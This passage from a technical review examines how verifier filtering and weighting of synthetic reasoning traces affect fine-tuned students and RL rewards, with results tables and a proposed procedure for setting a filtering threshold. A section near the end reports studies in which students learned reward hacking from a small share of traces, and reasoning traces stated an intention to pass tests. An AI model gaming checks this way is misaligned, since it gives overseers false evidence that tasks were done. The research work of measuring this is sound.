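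The student overtook the generator when the breakdown point was about 0.65, which corresponds to keeping 54% of the wrong predictions. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues describe this breakdown point as close to the generator's error rate, as the theorem requires, but the error rate was about 80%. Only about 32% of the selected predictions were correct at the crossover, so the student overtook the generator after training on mostly wrong data, which the theorem does not allow. The wrong predictions were often near misses, since 66.9% of all predictions were within 2% of the truth. The minimum precision therefore depends on how wrong the wrong answers are and whether they agree with each other, and is not always one half.

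In the third experiment, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B to summarise news on one eighth of a dataset of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all 307,000 articles. They used several methods to select the best 12.5%, 25% or 50% of these generated summaries, and trained new copies of Llama-2 on each selection. Selecting by overlap with the professional summaries worked best. When only the top 12.5% were kept, this method beat training on the full set of professional summaries.

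Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2 when fine-tuned, but selecting summaries with it worked no better than selecting at random. Llama-2 did better when it selected from its own summaries. Each model selected the texts that were least surprising to it, and the researchers suggest that Llama-2 favoured examples that were easy to learn. This is consistent with the finding that models are poor at catching their own errors, because the least surprising text is not necessarily correct, and the selection also changed which articles the student was trained on. It also shows that a model's skill at a task is a poor guide to its value as a selector. The breakdown point, measured on the generator's actual output, ranked the selectors correctly before any training.

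In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) extended the theory to finite data and to selection by difficulty. They calculated that keeping only a small set of hard examples was better than keeping everything only when data was plentiful and the generator was strong. Otherwise, keeping everything was better.

They use this to explain conflicting results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the AIME mathematics competition. Training on 1,000 selected traces gave a score of 56.7% on the 2024 problems, compared with 53.3% for training on all 59,000 traces they were selected from. But on the hardest AIME questions, scores rose from 28.4% with 1,000 traces to 64.9% with a million. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The competition has 30 problems, so the first difference is one problem. The second comparison mixes datasets from different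 sources, and training on one with 114,000 traces gave a lower score than training on one with 10,000.

### Retraining on filtered output

The calculations so far assume one round of selection. A developer may instead train a model on its own filtered output, use the new model to generate more data, and repeat. Yi and colleagues studied this loop with a verifier that is informative but biased. Their model is linear regression, which estimates a set of unknown coefficients. The verifier uses its own estimate of the coefficients, which may be somewhat off, and accepts any data point close enough to that estimate's prediction.

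Suppose the true value of a number is 10, the generator's first estimate is 7, and the verifier is most likely to accept numbers near 11. The generator produces numbers scattered around 7, and the verifier tends to accept the higher ones, so the next estimate is higher, perhaps 8. After a few rounds the estimate reaches 10, but it continues to 11 and stays there because the verifier is still most likely to accept numbers near 11.

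Yi and colleagues prove this more generally. Filtering can help at first because it adds outside information and, with enough synthetic data, reduces random error. In the long run, the estimate converges to the value built into the verifier. A stricter verifier changes the speed of convergence but not the final value. Making a biased verifier stricter therefore can't remove its bias, and early gains aren't evidence that later rounds will help.

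In the image experiment, a model first learned to draw handwritten digits from 500 real examples. After 40 rounds of retraining on filtered output, its digits looked comparable to those of a model trained on all 60,000 real examples. Without filtering, quality collapsed. The result suggests that a good verifier can keep retraining useful for many rounds, although drawing digits is a far simpler task than legal or medical reasoning. The convergence result doesn't apply to a developer who filters another model's traces once.

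### When a rejection costs only another attempt

Wrong rejections matter less than wrong acceptances if the generator can try again. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of learned verifiers around this difference. A verifier makes a soundness error when it accepts an incorrect step and a completeness error when it rejects a correct one. In the theory, the verifier sees one trace at a time, identifies the first faulty step or accepts the whole trace, and then learns the right verdict from an expert. The aim is to make as few mistakes as possible while keeping soundness errors within a budget.

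A verifier that may make no soundness errors can make many completeness errors. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 kinds of step is invalid and the verifier doesn't know which. To avoid all soundness errors, it has to reject each kind until the expert approves it, which can mean 999 wrongful rejections. If it may make one soundness error, it can accept everything until it makes that error, which reveals the invalid kind. Balcan and colleagues prove that allowing one more soundness error can prevent an arbitrarily large number of completeness errors, and they calculate the best possible trade-off for several families of verifiers.

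The verifier then guides a weak generator, which produces candidates for each step until the verifier accepts one. If the generator has even a small chance of producing a correct next step, this can yield a far more reliable system. The rate of wrong finished traces depends on the soundness errors, while completeness errors mostly cause extra attempts or no answer. This supports a strict verifier when a training set needs a fixed number of traces and generating more takes little compute, but not when the traces come from a fixed pool, where a wrongly rejected trace can't be replaced.

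The theory's guarantees assume that an expert corrects the verifier on traces that the verifier's own verdicts helped produce. Balcan and colleagues show that training the verifier instead on recordings of an expert working with the generator can greatly increase soundness errors, because a wrong rejection may lead the generator to steps that are not in the recordings.

Differences in which resource is scarce may also explain some conflicting advice. Some researchers tell practitioners to prioritise precision and others to maximise Youden's J, which Gupta and Joshi list as an open disagreement. Their survey concerns reinforcement learning, but the same choice arises in selecting data. Under the noise formula, precision alone determines the value of a training set of fixed size, whereas recall also matters when the pool of candidate traces is fixed.

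### Weighting instead of discarding

Instead of keeping or discarding each trace, a developer can weight it, so that doubtful traces influence the student less. Under the noise formula, the best weight is proportional to 2 × precision − 1 for the trace's group, and the pool's value is the sum of the groups' values. On ProofWriter, where 61% of rejected traces were correct, a rejected trace would get about a quarter of the weight of an accepted one. The pool would be worth 0.38, compared with 0.35 for the accepted traces alone. On BioASQ, a rejected trace would get 89% of the weight of an accepted one, and the pool would be worth 0.40, barely more than with equal weights. In this model, the best weights can't do worse than filtering, but they improve little on equal weights when the verifier barely separates correct traces from incorrect ones.

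Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, compared weighting with discarding in practice. A model trains on problems without known answers. It attempts each problem 64 times, the most common answer becomes the provisional label, and training rewards the attempts that match it. The most common answer may be wrong, so a small language model writes a Python program to solve the problem, and an attempt counts as verified if its answer matches the program's output. A verified attempt gets several votes instead of one.

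The verifier was poor by the usual standard. The next table shows its performance with three models, and the base accuracy and likelihood ratio implied by its published accuracy, precision and recall.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier precision | 25.0% | 39.4% | 38.2% |
| Verifier recall | 51.5% | 59.1% | 40.7% |
| Implied base accuracy | 13% | 20% | 20% |
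| Implied likelihood ratio | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| AIME 2024 score, plain vote → weighted vote | 15.8% → 20.8% | 13.3% → 17.1% | 36.4% → 40.0% |

Most verified attempts were wrong, but a verified attempt was about twice as likely to be right as an average one, which was enough to change some votes. Weighted voting beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of five models and three mathematics benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, giving verified attempts a weight of 5 worked best, and a weight of 2 came within 0.4 points of it. Counting only verified attempts, which amounts to an infinite weight, made results worse.

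The hard filter can fail when the verifier misses correct attempts. Suppose that 30 of the 64 attempts give the correct answer, but the verifier's program crashes on all of them, and the verifier approves only two attempts, which share a wrong answer. With a hard filter, the wrong answer wins by two votes to none. With a weight of 5 for approved attempts, the correct answer wins by 30 votes to 10, because the weighted vote still uses the agreement among unapproved attempts, which the hard filter discards.

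Weighting did not help when the verifier provided no useful information. When Liao and colleagues paired a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier with a generator of the same size, weighted voting averaged 14.3%, compared with 15.7% for plain voting. The verifier often did not follow its instructions and wrote a program that only printed the answer it was supposed to check.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about supervised fine-tuning, because these weights determine which answer to reward, not how strongly a student imitates each trace. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) also found that weighted votes beat plain ones when choosing an answer without further training. With two responses per problem, a weighted vote scored 72.7% on a mathematics benchmark and a plain vote 70.0%, partly because a plain vote cannot break a tie.

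### A procedure for setting the threshold

The procedure below uses the noise formula as a first approximation. A developer who cares about the reasoning as well as the answer can use validity precision throughout.

1. **Identify the limit.** Establish whether the number of training places or the number of available traces is fixed. If more traces are available at a price, work out how many the budget allows and treat that number as the pool.
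2. **Audit by group.** Divide the traces by verifier score, including the rejected ones, and have experts label a random sample from each group. Check important problem types separately, because a high average can hide a type on which most accepted answers are wrong. Exclude such a type or find another verifier for it.
3. **If places are fixed, start at the top.** Fill them from the group with the highest precision and move down only when it runs out. Set a minimum number of places for hard problems if the top group contains few of them.
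4. **If the pool is fixed, add groups in order of precision.** Compare the total value before and after each addition, and keep the combination with the highest value.
5. **Consider weights.** If the training software allows them, give each group a weight proportional to 2 × precision − 1, and leave out groups at or below 50%.
6. **Repeat the audit when the generator changes.** This includes every round in which a model trains on its own output. Use fresh expert labels, because the verifier cannot reveal its own bias.

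The earlier audit example had 30,000 high-scoring traces (96% correct), 10,000 with low but passing scores (72%) and 60,000 rejected ones (56.5%). If the training set has room for only 20,000 traces, the developer should use only high-scoring ones. If the developer can use the whole pool but can't add to it, the high-scoring traces are worth about 25,400 clean ones. Adding the low-scoring group raises that to 25,600, a negligible gain, and adding the rejected traces too reduces it to about 15,800. Weighting the traces instead of filtering them makes the whole pool worth about 28,300. If the audit had labeled 200 traces per group, the uncertainty in the estimates would be larger than the difference between the two filtered sets, so the developer could choose between them on other grounds, such as which covers more of the hard problems.

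## Does a larger share of correct answers make a better student?

Filtering is worthwhile only if the student learns more from the filtered traces. Feng and colleagues argue that it does, in three steps:

1. Traces that pass VeriCoT have correct answers more often than randomly chosen traces.
2. A training set with more correct answers produces a better student.
3. VeriCoT can therefore select better training data when nobody knows the answers.

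VeriCoT's published precision supports the first claim well for logic puzzles but only weakly for biomedical questions. The link between correct answers and better students needs separate evidence. When researchers trained students only on traces with wrong final answers, those students often did nearly as well as students trained on correct answers, though not on every task.

### Fine-tuning on verified traces

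In Feng and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the traces used to train a much smaller student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One copy of the student trained on about 1,200 traces that had passed both VeriCoT and its language-model judge, and another trained on randomly chosen traces. The tax law dataset has no training questions, so the test covers only biomedicine and logic puzzles. The table also includes the preference training and reinforcement learning results. All figures are percentages.

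| Training | BioASQ accuracy | Pass rate | Precision | ProofWriter accuracy | Pass rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4 | 22.8 | 83.1 | 47.5 | 21.8 | 76.7 |
| Random traces | 78.5 | 22.9 | 85.7 | 47.3 | 24.6 | 71.4 |
| Verified traces | 79.7 | 22.9 | 85.5 | 51.1 | 23.2 | 81.5 |
| Verified traces, then DPO | 79.4 | 26.8 | 83.5 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 82.8 |
| RL, reward for correct answers | 76.2 | 25.6 | 79.3 | 58.5 | 27.8 | 86.5 |
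| RL, reward also uses VeriCoT | 77.6 | 27.4 | 77.3 | 59.5 | 30.2 | 84.2 |

The precision columns describe the traces that the student wrote for the test questions after training, not the traces it trained on. Feng and colleagues do not report the share of correct answers in either training set, although their explanation depends on it. If the training traces resembled those in the earlier verification test, about 76% of the random ProofWriter traces and 94% of the verified ones had correct answers. For BioASQ the shares would be 81% and 84%, so filtering would have replaced only about 35 wrong answers in a set of 1,200.

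Students trained on verified traces scored 1.2 points higher on BioASQ and 3.8 points higher on ProofWriter than students trained on random ones. With 340 and 400 test questions, those gains amount to about 4 and 15 questions. Treating the two students' scores as independent gives 95% intervals of about −5 to +7 points on BioASQ and −3 to +11 on ProofWriter. A paired comparison would be more sensitive, because both students answered the same questions. But even if the ProofWriter students' results differed on only 60 questions, a net gain of 15 would fall just short of the usual 5% significance threshold.

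Fine-tuning also adds some randomness. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) repeated a similar experiment with five random seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.8 points in the scores. Feng and colleagues give only one score per student, so a difference of 1.2 points could easily come from the choice of seed.

Every question in the ProofWriter test set has the answer "true" or "false", so guessing randomly between the two would score about 50%. The student trained on verified traces scored 51.1%. The published example of a question also offers "unknown" as an option, which is never correct in this test set. A student could therefore gain several points just by choosing "unknown" less often. If many of the generator's wrong answers were "unknown", filtering them out would teach the student to do this. Counting each student's "unknown" answers would show whether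 this happened.

As Feng and colleagues' explanation predicts, the gain was larger on ProofWriter, where VeriCoT raises the share of correct answers most. But filtering with VeriCoT may also have changed the length, wording and difficulty of the training traces, so the comparison can't show that the larger share of correct answers caused the gain.

### Preference training and reinforcement learning with VeriCoT

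To build pairs for DPO, Feng and colleagues took questions whose first trace had passed VeriCoT, generated a second trace for each, and kept the questions where the second trace failed. This gave about 900 pairs, each with one accepted and one rejected trace. DPO raised the share of the student's traces that passed VeriCoT by 3.9 points on BioASQ and 4.6 on ProofWriter, but the student's accuracy fell by 0.3 points on BioASQ and rose by only 0.7 on ProofWriter.

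The way the pairs were made probably explains this. On BioASQ, about 80% of the traces that VeriCoT rejects have correct answers, so most pairs would have contained two correct answers. In those pairs, the preferred trace differed from the other only in wording or reasoning, so the result does not test whether correct answers make a better student.

The final version of the paper adds reinforcement learning runs using DAPO. One run rewarded correct answers, and the other also rewarded passing VeriCoT. Adding VeriCoT raised accuracy by 1.4 points on BioASQ (about five questions) and 1.0 point on ProofWriter (about four). Feng and colleagues warn that the runs lasted only four training steps. Both rewards also used gold labels, so neither run tests VeriCoT without them.

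On ProofWriter, the student rewarded for correct answers scored 58.5%, 7 points higher than the student fine-tuned on verified traces. Gold labels may be much more useful for training there than VeriCoT's verdicts, although a reward for correct answers would also quickly discourage the student from answering "unknown". On BioASQ, the student trained with the same reward scored slightly lower than it had before training.

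### Training only on wrong answers

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests the second claim most directly. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 traces for each of 3,000 mathematics problems, and an answer checker sorted them into 22,222 with correct answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of each student on the correct traces and another on the wrong ones. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after training with the standard objective.

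| Student | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

Across these students and a second training objective, training on traces with wrong answers gave 97.7% of the accuracy of training on traces with correct ones, and 94.7% of the improvement. Llama was the main exception, keeping only 79% of the improvement under the standard objective. The result also held outside mathematics. After training on science questions, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 38.5% on three non-mathematical benchmarks with wrong-answer traces and 37.6% with correct-answer traces.

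Students trained on wrong answers even improved on the problems they had trained on. Qwen3-4B-Base initially answered 13.1% of those problems correctly. After training on only wrong answers to them, it answered 34.6% correctly, compared with 36.4% for the copy trained on correct answers. The noise formula used earlier to compare purity with quantity can't explain this because it assumes that each example teaches a single label, whereas these traces averaged more than 1,300 tokens, only a few of which give the final answer.

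Yu, Liang and colleagues conclude that the students mainly learned working habits, such as breaking a problem into parts and finishing a derivation. The students already knew much of the mathematics. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 19.1% of the test problems in an average attempt, but it solved 62.8% at least once in 16 attempts. Training on either set more than doubled the share solved in an average attempt and raised the share solved at least once to about 70%. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B-Base trained only on 444 problems it could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. It improved about as much as a copy trained on the 3,000 random problems.

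The two training sets were not perfectly matched. The set of wrong answers was 16% larger and must have contained more traces on hard problems. But problem selection seems to have had little effect in these experiments. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers varied the number of problems from 500 to 16,000 while keeping the number of traces roughly fixed.

Increasing the share of correct answers in the training data from 0% to 100% raised accuracy by an average of only 0.9 points in the main comparison. If the effect were proportional, raising the share from 76% to 94%, as VeriCoT may have done on ProofWriter, would add less than 0.2 points, but the measured gain was 3.8. The effect may not be proportional, and it may differ between competition mathematics and logic puzzles, but the gap is a reason to look for other explanations of VeriCoT's result before attributing it to correct answers.

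### Discarding wrong answers from a small pool

If a student can still learn from wrong traces, removing them from a small pool discards useful training data. Yu, Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 512 correct traces and then added five times as many wrong ones. Average accuracy rose from 20.4% to 26.4%. The larger set also meant more training updates, so this result doesn't show that wrong traces are as good as additional correct ones. Adding wrong traces helped less as the number of correct traces grew.

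In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect while training a reasoning model to write shorter traces. They compared a full set of 1,000 traces with the 421 that had correct answers.

| Training set | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| All 1,000 traces | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| 421 correct traces | 43.3% | 33.3% |

Each of these competitions has 30 problems, so the full set was ahead by two problems on one and six on the other. Even the larger difference could be due to chance. The sets also differed in size by more than half, and filtering had removed many of the longest traces, which tend to be on the hardest problems. Fan and colleagues attribute the full set's advantage to its greater variety. Both sets relied on gold labels, because the method uses known answers to decide how much of each trace to keep. Training on either set also made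 the model considerably worse on AIME 2025, so the full set's lead on that test means only that it lowered the score less.

The experiment is better evidence about filtering a fixed pool, which usually removes hard problems along with wrong answers, than about correctness itself.

### Which errors matter

Many of the wrong traces in Yu, Liang and colleagues' experiment were nearly right. In one example, the problem is to multiply 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × ... × 2008/2004. The trace correctly uses the fact that almost everything cancels, but it starts the product one term too late and gets 503/2 instead of 502. A student that imitates this trace copies the right method with one mistake. The researchers therefore limit their conclusion to local mistakes and do not extend it to reasoning that fails completely.

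Chandra and colleagues tested both ordinary mistakes and complete failures. Gemma-2-27B wrote 64 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers built one training set from the solutions with correct answers and another from those with wrong answers. For most tasks, they also had correct solutions written by people. The table shows the best test accuracy that the student, Gemma-2-2B, reached during training.

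| Task | Human-written solutions | Model-written, wrong answers | Model-written, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Number puzzles (Countdown) | – | 16% | 36% |

Training on wrong machine-written solutions gave the student higher scores than training on correct human ones on all three tasks where Chandra and colleagues could compare them. They suggest that the machine-written text is easier to learn from because it is closer to the student's own output. A further result supports this: having Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions raised the student's MATH score from 17% to 20%.

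For filtering, though, the last two columns are the more relevant comparison, because accepted and rejected traces normally come from the same generator. Training on correct answers gave better results on three of the four tasks. In the five repeated MATH runs, the student averaged 22.3% after training on correct answers and 18.3% after training on wrong ones, a gap far larger than the variation between runs. On Countdown, where the task is to combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target, the student trained on correct answers did more than twice as well. The two other students Chandra and colleagues tried also did better with correct traces, by 16 and 17 points. A trace that misses the target never demonstrates a successful search, so it's not surprising that correctness matters more there.

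The researchers also asked Gemma-2-27B for solutions that were wrong at every step. In one problem, a recipe needs 24 lemons for 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons 4 gallons need. The wrong solution multiplies by the square root of the number of lemons, divides by a cube root, and gets 9.26 instead of 3. The researchers mixed these wrong solutions with correct ones in different proportions and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture.

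| Share of completely flawed traces | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH accuracy | 23% | 18% | 14% | 12% | 8% |

The untrained student scored 12%, so training only on such traces was worse than not training at all. Replacing a quarter of the correct traces with completely flawed ones lowered the score by 5 points, while replacing all the correct traces with ordinary wrong ones lowered it by 4. Two training sets with the same answer precision can therefore have very different effects. A verifier that catches invented formulas but misses small arithmetic errors might have mediocre precision and still remove the most harmful traces.

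Answer precision can also favour the worse of two traces. In one of Chandra and colleagues' examples, a student must choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. One trace counts some combinations more than once but still gets the correct answer, 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. Another splits the cases properly but miscounts the ways to choose two courses from three as six, so it gets 15. A filter based on answers keeps the first trace and rejects the second, although the second has the sounder method. When the researchers read ten of Gemma-2-27B's traces with correct answers, they judged the reasoning wrong in four. Of ten with wrong answers, six had only minor problems. These samples are tiny, but they help to explain why models often learned similar things from the two sets.

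### What the student already knows and who wrote the traces

The value of correct answers also depends on the student. In Chandra and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B already solved 53% of the MATH problems and 69% of the GSM8K problems before training, and no training set improved either score by more than a few points. It initially solved no Countdown problems without worked examples, but reached 34% after training on correct traces and 18% after training on wrong ones. A student that can already solve a kind of problem can disregard errors in a trace more easily than one still learning it.

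This limits what the mathematics results imply for law and medicine. If the student has already learned the relevant statutes or diseases, training may mostly improve how it organises its reasoning, and some wrong answers may do little harm. If the traces are its main source of facts, it has no independent way to detect false ones. None of these experiments trained students on legal or clinical traces with wrong answers.

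The choice of generator can matter as much as correctness. In *Hint Tuning*, a student trained on its own traces scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, while training on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, led to scores of 43.3% and 26.7%. Fan and colleagues attribute the gap to the effort of learning an unfamiliar style, but training on another set of external traces led to a score of 50.0% on HMMT, so the evidence is mixed.

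Yu, Liang and colleagues repeated their comparison with two other sources of traces. With Gemma3-12B as the generator, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 38.5% after training on correct answers and 38.4% after training on wrong ones. With much longer traces from Qwen3-4B in its "thinking" mode, the scores were 46.5% and 44.4%, respectively. Yu, Liang and colleagues did not test a frontier generator. A stronger generator's wrong traces might be closer to correct and therefore less harmful, but its remaining mistakes might be more plausible, and the student might be more likely to learn them.

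### Correct answers with false reasoning

VeriCoT is meant to check reasoning, so it also matters whether valid reasoning makes a better student when all the answers are correct. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested this in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* with three sets of reading questions. For each question, a program built a trace that named the type of question and quoted the passage containing the answer.

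One question asks where a man worked during his time at Haigazian University in 1965–66. In the valid trace, the relation is "during" and the quoted fact is that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. For the invalid version, the program used a wrong relation type and an irrelevant fact but kept the correct answer. Answer precision was therefore 100% in both training sets, while validity precision was 100% in the valid set and 0% in the invalid set. The table shows the accuracy of the students' final answers.

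| Dataset and student | No trace | Valid traces | Invalid traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

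Students gave better answers with valid traces in four of the seven comparisons and with invalid traces in three. These results fit Bhambri and colleagues' argument that valid traces do not reliably improve answers. But the table doesn't show that validity is irrelevant, since some of the differences are large in both directions. In five of the seven cases, the best student trained on no trace at all or did at least as well without valid traces, so students may not need the reasoning in these short templates. The steps may matter more in longer problems, as they did in the iGSM experiments, where traces from unrelated problems gave no benefit.

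Validity had a clearer effect on the students' own traces. On CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B quoted the right fact 79% of the time after training on valid traces and 57% after training on invalid ones. It named the right question type 47% of the time after valid traces and 20% after invalid ones. The student trained on invalid traces had higher answer accuracy, but a lawyer or doctor who relied on its explanations would often get a correct answer with a false reason.

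Answer accuracy also doesn't measure how readable a trace is. Bhambri and colleagues had 100 people rate four kinds of traces, with 25 people per kind. Raters gave the program's valid traces 4.86 out of 5 for helping them understand the conclusion, and gave DeepSeek-R1's long traces 3.31. Yet training on DeepSeek-R1's traces produced the most accurate students for all but one of the models tested. A developer may therefore need one kind of trace to train the student and another to explain its answers.

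### Habits that survive filtering

A small number of bad traces can also teach a habit that ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score from an automatic check without doing the task the check is meant to measure. Its researchers collected about 16,000 traces from OpenAI's o4-mini, and after filtering, about 1.2% still contained reward hacking.

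That was enough for some students to learn the habit. *Countdown-Code* reports that the habit resurfaced during reinforcement learning, which amplified it and spread it to other kinds of task. Most developers would be pleased with a training set that was 98.8% free of a problem, and so few traces would probably have too little effect on average accuracy to notice. This result limits what can be concluded from training on wrong answers. Random slips may largely cancel out across thousands of traces, but a student can learn a shortcut that is repeated in the same form.

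Measuring precision with the check that selected the data would not reveal reward hacking, because reward hacking passes that check by design. Expert auditors might recognise it, but if it occurs in 1.2% of traces, a random sample of 100 would contain no examples about 30% of the time.

Even correct labels may not prevent reward hacking. The LessWrong post *training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes a model that learned to reward hack from correctly labeled data. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. A check on the final output does not detect this reasoning.

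### The comparison that would settle the question

Feng and colleagues compared verified traces with random ones, and Yu, Liang and colleagues compared correct traces with wrong ones. Testing whether a verifier can substitute for gold labels requires three training sets from the same generator: one chosen at random, one filtered with gold labels, and one filtered by the verifier. Feng and colleagues could have included the set filtered with gold labels, because both of their training datasets have them.

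The sets also need the same number of traces and the same mix of problems and lengths. Researchers could generate 16 traces for each of several thousand problems and keep the problems with at least one correct trace and at least one accepted trace. For each of these problems, they would randomly pick one trace from all 16 for one set, one from the correct traces for another, and one from the accepted traces for a third. Where possible, they would choose traces of similar length.

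The performance gap between students trained on the random set and the gold-filtered set would measure how much correct answers help. If the gap were close to zero, raising the verifier's precision would not help that student on that task, at least in terms of answer accuracy. If gold filtering helped and filtering with the verifier did not, the verifier's precision would be too low for it to replace the labels. If the verifier's set produced the best student, something other than correct answers must explain the advantage.

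Comparing students trained on two more sets could identify that other factor. Both sets would contain only correct answers, but the verifier would have accepted every trace in one and rejected every trace in the other. If problems and lengths still matched and the accepted set produced a better student, that would be evidence that the verifier selects useful reasoning. The researchers should also score a sample of each student's own reasoning and test for habits such as reward hacking, since the students could differ in these ways even if their answers were equally accurate.

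Matching hides the verifier's effect on the mix of problems, so researchers would also need to run the filters without matching, as a developer would. Comparing the results with and without matching would show how much of any gain or loss comes from the choice of problems.

ProofWriter is a better first choice than BioASQ because VeriCoT raises the share of correct answers much more on ProofWriter. But the test needs far more than 400 questions. If two students differed on 10% of the questions, researchers would need about 2,000 questions to detect a 2-point difference in accuracy four times out of five. They would also need several training runs per set to separate that difference from the effect of the random seed.

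## When the verifier supplies the reward in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, each round of the verifier's scores changes the traces that the model writes next. Rejections also affect the model more than in supervised fine-tuning, because training makes rejected traces less probable instead of leaving them out. Precision describes only the accepted traces, so it doesn't cover the rejected traces that the model also learns from.

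### From verdicts to updates

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the usual method, compares several attempts at the same problem. The model writes, say, eight traces, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each trace's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the trace's advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the trace's probability. If the verifier accepts two of the eight traces, those two get an advantage of +1.73 each and the other six get −0.58 each. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

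Random errors weaken this signal by a factor that is easy to derive. For one problem, let p be the share of attempts that are correct, r the verifier's recall and f its false accept rate. Suppose that the verifier's errors depend only on whether a trace is correct. A correct trace then earns r on average and a wrong one earns f. With J = r − f, the average reward over all attempts is

p × r + (1 − p) × f = f + p × J

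Subtracting this average from the two expected rewards leaves

correct traces: r − (f + p × J) = (1 − p) × J

wrong traces: f − (f + p × J) = −p × J

For a perfect verifier, J is 1 and the two values are 1 − p and −p, so random errors multiply both by J. Rad and colleagues show that after dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong traces is J / σ.

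A verifier can have high precision and a J close to zero. On BioASQ, Feng and colleagues report a precision of 84.3% for VeriCoT, but its J was about 0.05. Used as a reward, VeriCoT would provide about a twentieth of the signal of a perfect verifier.

A verifier can also have low precision and a high J. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, checked programs written by Qwen3-4B for the competition problems in TACO, using only the tests published with each problem. Of the programs that passed, 64.5% were wrong, so precision was 35.5%. But the tests rejected 87.9% of the wrong programs and none of the correct ones, which gives a J of 0.88. Precision was low because only about 6% of all the programs were correct.

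GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so the relevant J is the one measured within each problem. The verifier in the earlier example with easy and hard problems had a pooled J of 33 points, but on any given problem it accepted correct and incorrect attempts at the same rate, so using it as the reward would teach the model nothing.

### What random errors do to training

In Rad and colleagues' simplest model, accuracy on a problem changes at a speed proportional to

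(J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

If J is positive, accuracy rises towards 100%. If J is zero, it doesn't change, and if J is negative, it falls towards zero. The size of J affects only the speed, so training with a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier, and a J of 0.05 would take about twenty times as many. Under the formula, no verifier can help with a problem that the model never solves, because p is then zero.

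This prediction assumes unlimited training and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Many developers add such a penalty. Accuracy then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J means a lower final accuracy.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight programs per problem. They ran each program against unit tests and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. They did five runs of 1,410 steps for each setting. The model initially solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt, and the table's precision column is calculated from that figure.

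| J | Recall | False accept rate | Precision at the start | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 40% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 100% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 17% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 11% | 0.2% |

J predicts the order of the results much better than precision does. The verifier with 40% precision and a J of 0.7 produced a better model than the one with 100% precision and a J of 0.3.

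When J was 0.3 in both cases, false rejects did less harm than false accepts. Dividing by the standard deviation may explain part of this. If every problem had an accuracy of 12.8%, the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong programs in groups of eight would be about 0.75 with only false rejects and 0.60 with only false accepts. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) found a difference in the same direction with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model's average score on six benchmarks was 48.4% with correct rewards, 47.8% with 10% false rejects and 46.8% with 10% false accepts.

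Rad and colleagues' theory predicts the opposite for late training, when almost every trace is correct. In the theory, the remaining error then shrinks with the square of training time if the verifier never rejects a correct trace, but only in proportion to training time if it sometimes does. Their experiment ended with accuracy at 21% or below, so it can't test this prediction.

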